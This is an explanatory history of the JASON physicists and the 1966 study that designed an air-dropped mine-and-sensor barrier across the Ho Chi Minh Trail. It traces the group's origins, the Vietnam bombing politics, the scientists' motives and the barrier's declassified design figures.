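# The JASON scientists and the Vietnam electronic barrier: an attempt to steer a war from inside

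## Who were the Jasons, and why did the Pentagon ask them for advice?

JASON is a group of academic scientists, almost all of them physicists in its early years, that has advised the United States government on military problems since 1960. In the summer of 1966, as the Vietnam War grew, its members (the Jasons) designed a barrier of air-dropped mines and electronic sensors across the routes by which North Vietnam sent troops and supplies into South Vietnam. Several of them hoped that a working barrier would let the United States stop bombing the North. The armed forces resisted the plan and reshaped it, then used its technology in a larger air war over Laos. A few years later, antiwar protesters denounced the Jasons on their own campuses. Declassified reports, letters and interviews document much of what came of this attempt to restrain a war by designing weapons for it.

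### How the group began and how it worked

The Jasons grew out of two plans, one from older physicists and one from younger ones. In 1958 John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner, Princeton physicists who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, joined the economist Oskar Morgenstern in running a summer session on defence problems for younger colleagues, called Project 137. The older men wanted it to lead to a permanent laboratory, but nobody suitable would leave a university post to run one. Some of the younger men preferred to go into business, and according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), a few physicists based at Berkeley began forming a consulting company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for his part in inventing the laser, contacted Herbert York, the physicist in charge of Pentagon research, and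 the two plans merged into a part-time group that cost less than a laboratory and let its members keep their jobs.

Townes was then working at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that several universities had set up in 1956 to bring academic experts to the Pentagon. IDA became JASON's home. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, dates the founding to 1959, when IDA created a Jason Division. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, dates it to January 1960, when about twenty physicists, mostly theorists, got together, and she writes that JASON "created itself". The two accounts are compatible, because IDA supplied the payroll and offices while the physicists chose the members. The name is not an acronym but was taken from the Greek myth by Mildred Goldberger, who was married to the first chairman, Marvin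 Goldberger.

York and Wheeler wrote personally to the people they wanted, such as Murray Gell-Mann of Caltech. Other early members included Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg. According to Bridger, the terms were a day a week during the academic year and several weeks in the summer, at roughly $200 a day. A few older scientists, including Wheeler, Wigner, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, served as senior advisers who could come and go as they liked. By the late 1960s JASON had about forty members, all with security clearances.

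JASON's money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had created in February 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The arrangement was unusually loose. Seymour Deitchman, an IDA physicist who had run counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon, recalled nearly forty years later in *An Insider's Account* that ARPA set aside one sum a year for all of JASON's work. By his account, officials briefed the members at a few meetings during the academic year, and the Jasons then decided what to study over about six weeks of summer. They had to clear their topics with the Defense Department, since somebody had to authorise the briefings, but Deitchman never knew it to reject one.

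David Katcher, JASON's executive secretary for its first seven years, described the group similarly in the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of David Katcher by Finn Aaserud* (1986). Nobody wrote task orders. A steering committee of four or five discussed possible subjects, and Katcher suspected that most of the good ones came from the few physicists who also advised the White House. They knew which technical uncertainties were holding up a decision and, unlike most people in the Pentagon, what their friends could do about them. This freedom caused some resentment. IDA's full-time analysts tended to find the visitors superficial, and administrators kept proposing fixed terms and rotation, which Katcher and his colleagues fended off. Katcher also wrote the summaries for military sponsors, because the Jasons would not, and he admitted that he understood the purpose of their papers better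 than the physics.

Katcher thought that many of the Jasons were there because they wanted peace. He reasoned that practical people with a new weapon will be tempted to try it, so somebody has to work out in detail what it would do. The early subjects suited that outlook. Finkbeiner lists nuclear test bans and missile defence as the main business of the first decade, with questions such as whether a satellite could detect the infrared signature of a missile launch, or whether an underground cave would muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test. A physicist can answer such questions with equations and a few measurements, but very few of the questions in Vietnam would be of that kind.

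### Summer studies

Summer studies began in 1948, before JASON existed. Each one brought a few dozen scientists together for two or three months, gave them secret information about one large defence problem, and left them to work on it. Holbrow (2006), in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*, explains that the arrangement appealed to both sides because the government got people it could never have hired, while the scientists kept their university posts and some independence. Most of the scientists had worked together on radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and they were used to seeing their ideas built.

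The study that led to the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic, shows how ambitious the format could be. In the early 1950s the Air Force was glad to pay for research on radar and computers, but its leaders did not want a continental air-defence network. They expected 70 per cent of Soviet bombers to get through the existing system, doubted that anyone could improve it much, and feared that the money would come out of the budget of the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear retaliation. A group of physicists around Jerrold Zacharias of MIT disagreed. Researchers had recently found that radio waves reflected off a layer of the upper atmosphere could carry messages over long distances, so isolated Arctic stations could report what their radar detected. In the summer of 1952 the group met at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory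 to build its case, and recommended starting work on test stations at once.

A year earlier, the Air Force had refused to accept an unwelcome report from another summer study, Project Vista, which had proposed small nuclear weapons for the Army, and the copies had disappeared inside the Pentagon. This time one of the physicists, Lloyd Berkner, took the ideas to the State Department and the National Security Resources Board before the report reached the Air Force. Two newspaper columnists had already made the dispute public. President Truman signed the directive on 31 December 1952, and by July 1957 the line had 58 stations across 3,000 miles of Alaska and Canada.

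Zacharias and a few others, including Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the radar partly because they believed that a country with good warning would feel less pressure to strike first in a crisis. A small group of scientists had thus used hardware to push strategy in a safer direction, over the objections of the service that had to run it. Zacharias was still organising studies in 1966, when he helped convene the one that led to the barrier, and he might understandably have expected the same approach to work again. But the country had built the radar line and kept the bombers too, and the scientists had suffered for their success. Air Force leaders fed a hostile article to *Fortune*, and Holbrow recounts that resentment of this kind of meddling played a significant part in the 1954 hearings that stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance.

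Unlike the earlier studies, JASON was permanent and chose its own problems. It also arrived as such studies were becoming somewhat less influential. Holbrow notes that scientists' influence diminished in the 1960s, partly because the services were training their own analysts.

### The President's scientists and McNamara

The President's Science Advisory Committee stood above JASON. President Eisenhower created it after Sputnik by moving an existing panel into the White House and enlarging it. He made James Killian, the president of MIT, his special assistant for science. The committee's members included Bethe, the physicist I. I. Rabi, the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner and the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian. They could usually take their advice straight to the President, and they were willing to tell him not to build things. In 1958 Kistiakowsky's missile panel called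 for cancelling the Jupiter missile. Wiesner's panel opposed large-scale development of the Zeus anti-missile system because an attacker could surround each warhead with decoys. The committee's membership overlapped with JASON's, so Jasons usually had ready access to someone who saw the President. The American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Goldberger* (1986) covers JASON's role as a training ground for the committee.

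The committee's great success was the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Wiesner, by then President Kennedy's science adviser, had argued for a total ban, often alone among senior officials. That June the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, signalled that they might testify against one in the Senate. The Senate approved the partial treaty by 80 votes to 19. Dyson testified for it, and Bridger counts four JASON members or advisers among the nine leading signers of a public statement in favour of a ban. But JASON was never a peace lobby. Two of its senior advisers, Teller and Wheeler, signed an Air Force report that called a test ban a danger to national security.

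The scientists who wanted arms control concluded from the events of 1963 that patient work inside the government was effective. That was reasonable but slightly too favourable, because the number of American nuclear weapons had risen by 150 per cent under Kennedy.

They also had an ally in Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961. Eisenhower's policy had rested on massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with an all-out nuclear strike. McNamara rejected a nuclear first strike and favoured "flexible response", which meant having enough conventional forces to fight a small war without nuclear weapons. The President's scientists had already been asking for this. In January 1960 Kistiakowsky complained that the services were neglecting the weapons needed for limited war, and later that year Wiesner warned Kennedy, then a candidate, to prepare for "jungle fighting in the far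 east".

In June 1961 ARPA began Project AGILE, a research programme for guerrilla wars that covered light rifles, tactical helicopters, napalm and chemical defoliants. Bridger argues, it seems rightly, that the strategic outlook that made McNamara attractive to arms controllers also led the country into Vietnam with such confidence.

JASON followed the shift in the spring of 1964, when a new panel under the physicist William Nierenberg took up counterinsurgency. That summer Bernard Fall, a leading writer on Vietnam, lectured to the group on the country's history and culture. It is hard to say how much of JASON's work the war then took up. Kenneth Watson, one of the founders, remembered it as the predominant activity from 1965 to 1969, but Bridger finds only six papers that clearly concern it among the more than forty on JASON's publication list for 1965 and 1966. Most of the rest are about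 nuclear weapons. The group was also a little bored. In September 1964 Goldberger was worrying about how to keep members involved, and in January 1966 Katcher complained of how passive they had become.

### The war at the start of 1966

At the beginning of 1965 the United States had 23,300 military "advisors" in South Vietnam, according to *‘I Made Mistakes’* (2019), a study of McNamara's war policy. They were helping its government fight the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas supported by North Vietnam. In February the guerrillas raided an airfield at Pleiku, and President Johnson responded with air strikes on the North. A month later, as Time's *Pentagon Papers* recounts, he approved a sustained bombing campaign called Rolling Thunder. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes how the reprisals grew step by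 step into a campaign of rising intensity. By the end of the year more than 180,000 American troops were in the South.

The bombing was meant to hurt North Vietnam gradually, with the threat of worse to come, until the government in Hanoi agreed to negotiate. It was also meant to reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South. In 1965, American aircraft flew 25,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) and dropped 63,000 tons of bombs, under tight rules. A government intelligence estimate, *Reactions to Continuation or Termination of the Pause in Air Attacks* (1966), describes a pattern of no strikes close to the Chinese border or inside set perimeters around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. According to the foreword of Van Staaveren's *Gradual failure* (2002), the Air Force's history of the campaign's first two years, the service had never "operated with so many restraints and to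 so little effect".

Interdiction is the military term for attacks on the routes and transport that supply a battlefield. Here the main target was the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths that left North Vietnam through a few mountain passes, ran south through Laos and came out in South Vietnam. The passes were very hard to close, even though they looked like bottlenecks. Deitchman recalls that the road at the Mu Gia pass was a ledge cut into a steep hillside. Aircraft bombed the area constantly but could rarely hit the road itself, and when they did, repair crews reopened it so fast that traffic hardly stopped.

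Laos was officially neutral under an agreement that the United States, North Vietnam and a dozen other governments had signed in Geneva in 1962, which required foreign troops to leave the country. North Vietnam kept thousands of soldiers there to run the trail, and denied it. The United States had been bombing in Laos since 1964 and did not admit that either. Washington was unwilling to send a large ground force into a country whose neutrality it claimed to respect, so it relied on aircraft to attack the trail.

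McNamara and the Joint Chiefs drew opposite conclusions from the first year. *‘I Made Mistakes’* argues that McNamara had come to support bombing in 1964 as a substitute for sending ground troops. By the end of 1965 he had both the bombing and the troops. From the start, the Chiefs had disliked the gradual approach and wanted a much heavier campaign. Their relations with McNamara were "never good", according to the jacket of the Pentagon's official history, *McNamara, Clifford, and the burdens of Vietnam, 1965-1969*, and grew worse as he kept rejecting their advice.

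In late December 1965 Johnson stopped the bombing to see whether Hanoi would talk. The pause lasted 37 days, according to the chronology in the Pentagon Papers, and produced no negotiations. By then, military and civilian officials in Washington broadly agreed that Rolling Thunder had failed to deter the North. The Joint Chiefs blamed the restrictions on the bombing and wanted to hit oil storage, transport and industry and to mine the harbours. The intelligence agencies doubted that heavier bombing would achieve much more. Johnson resumed bombing on 31 January 1966 with a limited campaign that satisfied nobody, and McNamara's influence over the war began to decline, according to *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*.

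Secretary of Defense McNamara had a bombing campaign that was not working and military advisers who recommended more bombing. Deitchman recalls that the scientists made the first move. The Jasons were troubled by the bombing and thought they might help find a way out. With Kistiakowsky's help, they asked whether McNamara would welcome a study that summer, and he said yes.

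## Why did scientists who doubted the bombing propose a barrier?

Deitchman was describing the approach to McNamara from JASON's side, but professors at Harvard and MIT, most of whom did not belong to JASON, began it. In the winter of 1965–66 they were looking for a way to end the war, or failing that the bombing of the North, but the White House was ignoring their political advice. Officials were more willing to listen when the professors talked about sensors and mines.

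### Two versions of a barrier

McNamara came back from Vietnam in November 1965 wanting fresh ideas. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had worked in Kennedy's White House, visited him twice in December. Kaysen belonged to a loose circle of Harvard and MIT professors, some with Pentagon ties, who met to look for ways out of the war. He called it a "floating crap game". According to Deborah Shapley's 1993 biography of McNamara (quoted at length in bfeldman68, *Columbia University's IDA Jason Project 1960s Work*, 2008), the circle told McNamara that a string of new devices could run from the coast along the 17th parallel, the line between the two Vietnams, and on across Laos. The devices included mines dropped from aircraft, remotely guided fire, and tiny sensors that could pick up footsteps.

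Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant, proposed a more old-fashioned version in writing in January 1966. He sent it to his friend John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs and one of the main planners of McNamara's war strategy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes Fisher's proposal as a 160-mile barrier across Vietnam and Laos, made of minefields, barbed wire, ditches and military strong points, with a defoliated strip on each side. Fisher argued that if the barrier stopped the infiltration, the United States could stop bombing the North.

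The magazine credits Fisher with the idea that McNamara took up. That is probably too simple, since Kaysen had been in McNamara's office a few weeks earlier, and others had suggested defensive lines before 1965. Officials had generally rejected those proposals because they would tie down too many soldiers.

McNaughton passed Fisher's proposal to McNamara about six weeks later with only slight changes, and McNamara asked the military for comment. The Joint Chiefs replied that clearing and securing the ground would take six or seven Army divisions, and that completing the barrier might take up to 48 months. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, and Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who commanded all American forces in the Pacific, also opposed it.

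These were serious objections, even if the Chiefs had other reasons for disliking the plan. A division had more than 15,000 soldiers, so the Chiefs' estimate came to roughly 100,000 men, over half the American troops in South Vietnam at the start of the year. Sending them would have greatly enlarged a war the plan was meant to limit. And a barrier finished in 1970 gave little reason to stop bombing in 1966. Anyone who wanted to rescue the idea had to find a way to build the barrier quickly and with few troops, which suggested using Kaysen's sensors and air-dropped mines.

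### From letters to a summer study

Kistiakowsky had campaigned for Johnson in 1964 and was rewarded with a seat on a panel of presidential advisers on foreign policy. The panel met once or twice during the campaign and never again, but nobody had formally dismissed him, so in January 1966 he used his title as an adviser to write to the President. He urged a defensive strategy in which American forces would hold secure enclaves along the coast and around Saigon. He sent the letter through Bill Moyers, a presidential aide, to bypass McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Bundy answered it anyway, and Kistiakowsky found the reply "deliberately insulting".

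By then he was meeting regularly with Kaysen, Wiesner, Zacharias, the chemist Frank Long, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. They called themselves the Cambridge Discussion Group, and several had belonged to Scientists and Engineers for Johnson, a 1964 campaign committee. Galbraith assured Johnson that April that their purpose was "assistance and not criticism". Wiesner was blunter when Elinor Langer interviewed him and Kistiakowsky together in August 1971. He told her, in *Presidential Advisors*, that the group had wanted an acceptable way to stop the war, and that whenever an idea looked good to all sides they tried to get the President to listen. By Kistiakowsky's account, the White House dismissed every proposal without discussing its substance.

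They got further by asking for data. The group had started to look seriously at an enclave plan that James Gavin, a retired general, had proposed, and realised that they did not know where the troops were or where the civilians lived. One of them made a telephone call, which Wiesner believed was to McNaughton. McNaughton sent one of McNamara's assistants, Adam Yarmolinsky, with facts and figures. After more discussions, McNaughton's office offered to pay for a summer study.

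The administration had its own reasons to welcome the scientists' help. In March 1965 Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official who worked on arms control, had urged Bundy to see Kistiakowsky. Keeny thought Kistiakowsky could keep some of his Cambridge colleagues "from straying too far off the reservation". McNamara really was short of ideas, so the study was not just a way of keeping professors quiet. But an invitation to help with secret work makes it harder for people to criticise the war in public, and Keeny had seen the political value of that a year before anyone proposed a summer study.

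On 15 April 1966 Zacharias wrote to Gell-Mann that he and his colleagues had been meeting with Defense Department officials about a special study of Vietnam. He hoped that a fresh look at tactics and technology would turn up military alternatives "less costly and more likely to lead to a political solution". His draft proposal called for a steering committee of six and up to fifty scientists and engineers, who would compare further escalation, the existing policy and several kinds of de-escalation. The subjects included "sealing off" South Vietnam. The draft went to Wiesner, Killian, Rabi, Deitchman and the physicists Luis Alvarez and Richard Garwin, among others, with an invitation to a first meeting in early May at the MIT Faculty Club penthouse.

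McNamara agreed to sponsor the work and sent back a list of what he wanted the scientists to examine. *SCIENCE AGAINST THE PEOPLE* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a booklet by antiwar scientists at Berkeley, quotes the list from the Pentagon Papers. It begins with "a fence across the infiltration trails" and goes on to warning systems, night reconnaissance, defoliation and weapons for denying an area to the enemy. The Pentagon Papers remark that the study then seized on "the very idea McNamara had suggested", but McNamara had got the idea from Cambridge. By the summer it had passed from Kaysen and Fisher to McNamara and back to a study that Kaysen's friends had organised, and nobody along the way had much reason to ask whether a barrier was the right thing to study.

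### Where JASON came in

JASON had been moving towards the same subject on its own. Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist and JASON member, later recalled that Gell-Mann had led a small group on problems related to Vietnam as early as the summer of 1961. The group's papers from 1965 and 1966 include *Air Sown Mines*, *Interdiction of Trucks from the Air at Night* and *Manned Barrier Systems*. At JASON's spring meeting in 1966, while Zacharias was sending out his letters, Nierenberg was assembling a panel on how to interrupt traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

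The two efforts merged that spring. The Cambridge organisers needed somebody to handle security clearances and payroll, so they called Jack Ruina, the president of IDA. In a passage from Finkbeiner's *The Jasons* that bfeldman68 reproduces, Ruina remembers being asked for a Vietnam study under IDA's name, but not whether Kistiakowsky, Wiesner or Zacharias made the call. The Cambridge group became known as "Jason East".

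The name has confused people ever since. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that 47 Jasons carried out the study with 20 IDA analysts. The Pentagon Papers also give 47, but as the number of scientists, and JASON had only about forty members. Dyson, by contrast, says in Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, recorded in 1998, that the barrier "wasn't ours". He describes Jason East as a separate, higher-level operation in Massachusetts that borrowed JASON's administration, while "the real JASON" was in California.

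Dyson is right about who started the interdiction work. Lewis Branscomb, a physicist then in JASON, told Aaserud (1986), in *Lewis Branscomb*, that an inner group around Kistiakowsky had begun it as a separate project. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who joined JASON in its first years, told Aaserud (1986), in *Henry Kendall*, that he did not think the effort had started in JASON, although Jasons largely staffed it.

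But Dyson is wrong about the design. Deitchman remembers working out the basic scheme one afternoon with five Jasons, and he names Kendall and the Caltech physicists Fredrik Zachariasen and George Zweig among them. Gell-Mann and Nierenberg helped prepare the final report, which IDA issued as a JASON study. Dyson was speaking after protesters had spent years attacking his friends over the barrier. He had also worked on something else that summer, so he may never have seen much of the work on it.

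Accounts differ on where and when the study took place. Most place it at Dana Hall, a girls' school in Wellesley, Massachusetts, and one says it ran from 16 to 25 June, with guards on the buildings day and night. The organisers had planned two sessions there of two weeks each. Deitchman also places the afternoon with the five Jasons at a girls' school in Massachusetts, but he calls it a preliminary meeting, in late April or early May. He says the summer study itself took place in an empty dormitory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from early July to the middle of August. Robert Gomer, a chemist and Jason, also writes in his short account, *What is JASON?*, that JASON met in Santa Barbara that summer.

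A memo from the physicist Leon Lederman to Zacharias, dated 24 June 1966, mentions the talent "assembled in Wellesley", so the June session certainly happened. Most likely, both groups met at Dana Hall in June for briefings and a first sketch, and the Jasons then spent the rest of the summer in California turning the sketch into a design. Deitchman, who warns his readers about his memory, has probably dated the June meeting a month or two too early, since a school would hardly have had room for several dozen physicists in term time.

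### What the participants wanted

The best evidence about motives is what people wrote in the spring of 1966, before anyone knew how the barrier would turn out. The most candid letter came from George Rathjens, who ran the IDA division that evaluated weapons systems. On 6 April he told Kistiakowsky that he had become, to a substantial degree, an instrument of a policy he very much disagreed with and had little chance of influencing. The bombing of the North had nearly made him resign. He had told himself that he should stay because he could do more from inside, but he could not tell whether this was right or "just a rationalization for doing the easy thing". He still offered to help with the study, but added that the country's worst errors were political and moral and that he was qualified, if at all, only on the military side.

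Kistiakowsky replied that he felt the same way about Vietnam. He had "considerable misgivings" about whether anything useful would come of the study, but he had already tried a letter to the President and got nowhere, and he would take part because he knew of "no obviously better alternative". His doubts contrast sharply with some later accounts, which portray him as a confident technologist.

Zacharias was more hopeful. He said he organised the study because the war was escalating and the death toll was heavy. Yet in his draft proposal he also wrote of improving the chances of "achieving military objectives", which a supporter of the war could have written. Perhaps he was wording a peace plan so that the Pentagon would fund it. He may also have meant it, since somebody could want the South to survive and still think the bombing was useless. Kaysen's stated aim is similarly ambiguous. He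 wrote in a later memoir that he, Wiesner and Kistiakowsky had persuaded McNamara to back a study of "more effective ways than bombing".

The evidence for how far the Jasons shared the organisers' doubts comes mostly from later memories. Kendall told Aaserud that he had seen early on that American involvement in South Vietnam was unwise, and that there was a "near unanimous feeling" in JASON that it would end badly. He was speaking twenty years later, when nearly everyone thought so. In the same interview he acknowledged that political views in the group varied somewhat. The Pentagon Papers describe the 47 scientists as men "not identified with the vocal academic criticism" of Johnson's policy. That description fits both private doubters and supporters, and either would have been more likely than open opponents to be invited to do secret work.

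Some of them also found the problem interesting. Deitchman was drawn to the barrier because he knew the machinery that might go into it from his time at the Pentagon. In a memo from Wellesley, Lederman proposed bringing in physiologists and biochemists to see whether an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project could produce a system "in time to stop this war". He evidently wanted peace and thought that enough clever people could invent a way to achieve it. Jasons had worked on the war before without much visible discomfort. When ARPA worried in March 1965 that Nierenberg's counterinsurgency paper might expose the group to criticism, Katcher answered that, as far as he could tell, nobody was ashamed of it.

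Gomer, Dyson, Weinberg and a fourth Jason, Courtenay Wright, were more worried about the war getting bigger. That summer they wrote a separate study of what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Gomer recalls that they thought it would be "immoral folly" but knew that moral arguments would have little effect on the people in power, so they looked for military ones. Dyson explained to Web of Stories why he stayed in JASON. During the Second World War he had worked for RAF Bomber Command, the British force that bombed German cities, and he had concluded that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. Edwin Salpeter, another Jason physicist, drew the opposite conclusion from the same war and resigned.

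Loyalty to McNamara is harder to document, because nobody gives it as a reason. But Wiesner and Kaysen had worked alongside him under Kennedy, and by 1966 he was the one senior official who might turn their doubts into policy. A barrier gave him an alternative to the failing bombing campaign, which he could use to keep arguing against the Joint Chiefs.

### The argument for substitution

Fisher had made the core argument in January that a barrier should be built to stop the infiltration so that the bombing could stop. The barrier would replace the bombing rather than add to it. The reasoning has four steps.

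1. The best remaining defence of bombing the North is that it reduces the flow of men and supplies to the South.
2. A barrier across the routes would reduce that flow more effectively.
3. Once the barrier is working, the bombing has lost its main defence.
4. The President can then stop the bombing, which may open the way to negotiations.

McNamara accepted the first step. He held that the United States was trying to stop North Vietnam's infiltration and did not want to destroy the country. The Joint Chiefs did not accept it, because they still believed that much heavier bombing could force Hanoi to give in. Even a good barrier could not replace bombing meant for that purpose.

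The second step is a technical claim, and the only one of the four that physicists were especially qualified to judge.

The third has a gap in its logic. Suppose, for illustration, that the barrier stops half of the traffic that reaches it and the bombing stops a tenth of the traffic before it gets there. Then 50 per cent gets through with the barrier alone and 45 per cent with both. The barrier has halved the bombing's contribution from ten percentage points to five, but a general whose men face the troops who get through would still want those five points. Only a perfect barrier would make the bombing useless as interdiction. With any other barrier, whatever its design, somebody still has to decide that the remaining gain is not worth the lost pilots, the dead civilians and the risk of a wider war.

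So the fourth step depended on people outside the study. McNamara would have to persuade Johnson to order the halt over the Joint Chiefs' objections. Deitchman's wording is more cautious than Fisher's. He says that a barrier might "ease the pressure to bomb" the North. Zacharias had already seen, with the Arctic radar line, that a new defence need not displace the bombers. The scientists could have asked for a promise of a bombing halt before they designed anything, but they had little to bargain with, and Kistiakowsky's letter suggests how the White House would have answered.

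The military understood that some of the scientists hoped a barrier would allow the bombing of the North to stop. In the autumn of 1966 Westmoreland recorded his suspicion that "certain parties" thought it would, and he called this "completely unrealistic thinking".

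## What did the scientists design?

*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) proposed scattering mines and microphones from aircraft over some 6,000 square kilometres of forest and mountain, mostly in Laos. Patrol aircraft would monitor the microphones day and night and call in bombers whenever the microphones picked up soldiers or trucks. IDA issued the report in August 1966 as Study S-255, and the Pentagon's research agency approved it for unrestricted release in 1993.

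The cover lists nine authors in alphabetical order. Four of them (Gell-Mann, Lederman, Kendall and the Princeton experimentalist Val Fitch) later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, but the report contains very little physics. Speaking of the Project 137 briefings of 1958, Fitch told Aaserud (1986), in *Val Fitch*, "As soon as you're presented with a problem, you immediately start inventing." In 1966 the group mostly resisted the urge to invent. They admitted that devising new technology would have made better use of some members' talents. But anything that took two or three years would come too late, because by then the war might have escalated or changed so much that a barrier no longer mattered. So they set themselves the "more prosaic task" of combining equipment that the armed services already had or would have soon.

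### The trail as the scientists understood it

Nobody in Washington had a clear picture of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, so the group began by assembling one. Deitchman later recalled the result as the first real account of how the trail system worked. The briefers included the CIA, the service chiefs, the American ambassador to Laos, a geologist who had spent months studying prisoners' statements and aerial photographs, and an Air Force captain who had run the teams that watched the roads. They contradicted one another on whether trucks drove with their lights on, whether soldiers ever rode in them, and whether the depots along the way held much food. For its design, the group assumed that between 4,500 and 7,000 soldiers came down the trail each month and that trucks carried between 30 and 300 tons of supplies a day.

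The soldiers walked in battalions, split into companies or platoons about a day apart. They used cleared paths a metre or two wide and camped near rest stations a few hours' march from each other. There were many paths, but only two seemed to carry most of the men. Supplies came mainly by truck. About 600 trucks were working in Laos at any time. They moved at night in convoys of about ten, at five to ten miles an hour. Porters carried the rest of the supplies on their backs or on bicycles. They sang and shouted as they went, which the group took as a sign that they did not fear attack.

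American aircraft were already flying about 5,000 sorties a month over the Laotian panhandle, ten times the rate of 1965. They had stopped daytime driving in one area, but enough trucks still got through at night to support the war, and the bombing had little effect on the men on foot. The group thought this was because the system had no single critical point. Even the Mu Gia pass had seven bypasses, and with enough effort porters could replace the trucks entirely. Only an attack on a large area at once seemed likely to work.

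A parallel group looked at a physical fence along the border and found it unattractive because of the rough terrain, the risk of ambush and the extra troops it would need, to which the Joint Chiefs had already objected. The Jasons kept a fence only as an optional extension from the eastern end of their barrier to the sea.

The scientists compared four locations and preferred the shortest, which ran from the foothills of South Vietnam westward into Laos, roughly along Route 9. They listed the difficulty of denying "such a large system" among the site's disadvantages, since Washington wanted to go on denying its operations in Laos so that the Soviet Union could overlook them.

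### Stopping men on foot

The part of the barrier aimed at foot traffic covered a zone of about 100 by 20 kilometres. The designers assumed that the North Vietnamese could clear mines from the two trails they used most, where the earth was bare and people passed constantly, so the plan for those trails relied on microphones and bombs. Mines in the rest of the zone were meant to stop the North Vietnamese from opening new trails to get around the bombing.

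The mines were a small anti-personnel type called Gravel, which aircraft could drop in huge numbers. They would cover about twenty valleys and their slopes. The designers treated this area as equivalent to a strip 100 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide with mines on half of it, or 250 square kilometres. Thirteen million mines over that area is about one for every 19 square metres. Aircraft would replace them every month, because the designers hoped most would last about that long in the damp.

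If the mines lie at random and a walker cannot see them, his chance of crossing unharmed is e^−λ, where λ is the average number of mines he would step on in a crossing. The declassified scan is damaged at this point, but λ appears to be 3.5, which gives a chance of about 3 per cent.

A rough calculation supports that reading. The typical crossing was 2.5 kilometres, or about 3,300 steps. If each footstep covers about 200 square centimetres, the walker treads on 67 square metres. At 52,000 mines per square kilometre, he would step on 3.5 mines on average.

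The 3 per cent applies to the first man across. Anyone following in his footsteps runs a much smaller risk. A determined party might well clear a path one metre wide across the whole 2.5 kilometres, since it would contain only about 130 mines. The designers therefore put microphones in the minefield too, to pick up the explosions. If the North Vietnamese kept trying to cross at a new place, the patrols would almost certainly notice within two days.

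On the two main trails, detection would work roughly as follows. Aircraft scatter bomblets the size of an aspirin along a 20-kilometre stretch. The bomblets go off loudly underfoot but do not injure anyone wearing shoes. The aircraft also drop 100 microphones, which hang from parachutes in the treetops or stick in the ground. These are modified sonobuoys, the floating listening devices the Navy uses to find submarines. When a platoon of 40 or 50 men walks south along the stretch and a soldier steps on a bomblet, a microphone within about 200 feet picks up the bang and starts transmitting. Miles away, in a Navy P-2 patrol aircraft, an indicator shows an operator which microphone it is.

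The crew waits for a pattern of bangs before starting an attack. The pattern places the platoon within about half a square kilometre. The patrol aircraft then drops Gravel to pin the men there and calls in strike aircraft. These fly first to the patrol aircraft, which directs them to the target area and marks it with smoke by day or flares by night. The pilots do not need to see anyone, because they cover the whole area with cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets widely. Other aircraft then sow fresh mines.

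The microphones were to lie in 17 rows across the trail, 1.2 kilometres apart, with five or six in each row. With a range of 200 feet in each direction, a row would cover about two thirds of the one-kilometre width. A platoon might get past one row unheard but was unlikely to get past all 17. The range was the weak point because the scientists had only estimated it. The microphone was built to detect vehicles, and nobody had yet shown that it would pick up the bomblets over the noise of the forest's many birds.

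The designers aimed to kill about 30 per cent of each group that the aircraft struck, and expected about six strikes a day if 7,000 men a month were on the move. They presumed that the enemy would not continue to "run the gauntlet" with such losses, and much of the design depends on this presumption. By the same figures, if the North Vietnamese had kept coming and the aircraft had struck every platoon, about 2,100 men would have died each month and 4,900 would still have got through, which is within the range the group gave for the existing flow.

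That assumption was odd because another part of the same summer study concluded, as the Pentagon Papers record, that the planners of Rolling Thunder had underestimated North Vietnam's tenacity.

### Stopping trucks

The other part of the barrier covered an area of about 100 by 40 kilometres where drivers had fewer roads to choose from. Spotter planes already patrolled it by day. Trucks are loud enough for microphones to detect at about 2,000 feet without bomblets, so one microphone per mile of road would be enough. Four patrol aircraft would listen around the clock. At dusk they would also drop mines along stretches of road to slow the convoys and make it dangerous for drivers to leave their trucks. The mines would become harmless within a day so that friendly ground teams could still work in the area.

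The designers calculated the number of strikes from the traffic. Nine convoys a day, each with ten trucks carrying two tons apiece, would move 180 tons. For each convoy, the designers allowed one F-4 fighter-bomber with 24 cluster bombs, or 270 sorties and about 6,500 cluster bombs a month. Again they assumed that the pilots would not see the individual trucks and would bomb a position worked out from the microphones. They calculated that achieving the same result with ordinary bombs would have taken about 200 times as many bombs and sorties.

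The report's summary describes the figure of 180 tons as based on "likely upper limits", but the body describes it as roughly the average of the low and high estimates, and the high estimate was 300 tons. At 300 tons a day, the truck part would need 450 sorties and 10,800 cluster bombs a month, two thirds more than planned. An official who read only the summary would have thought 180 tons was close to the worst case.

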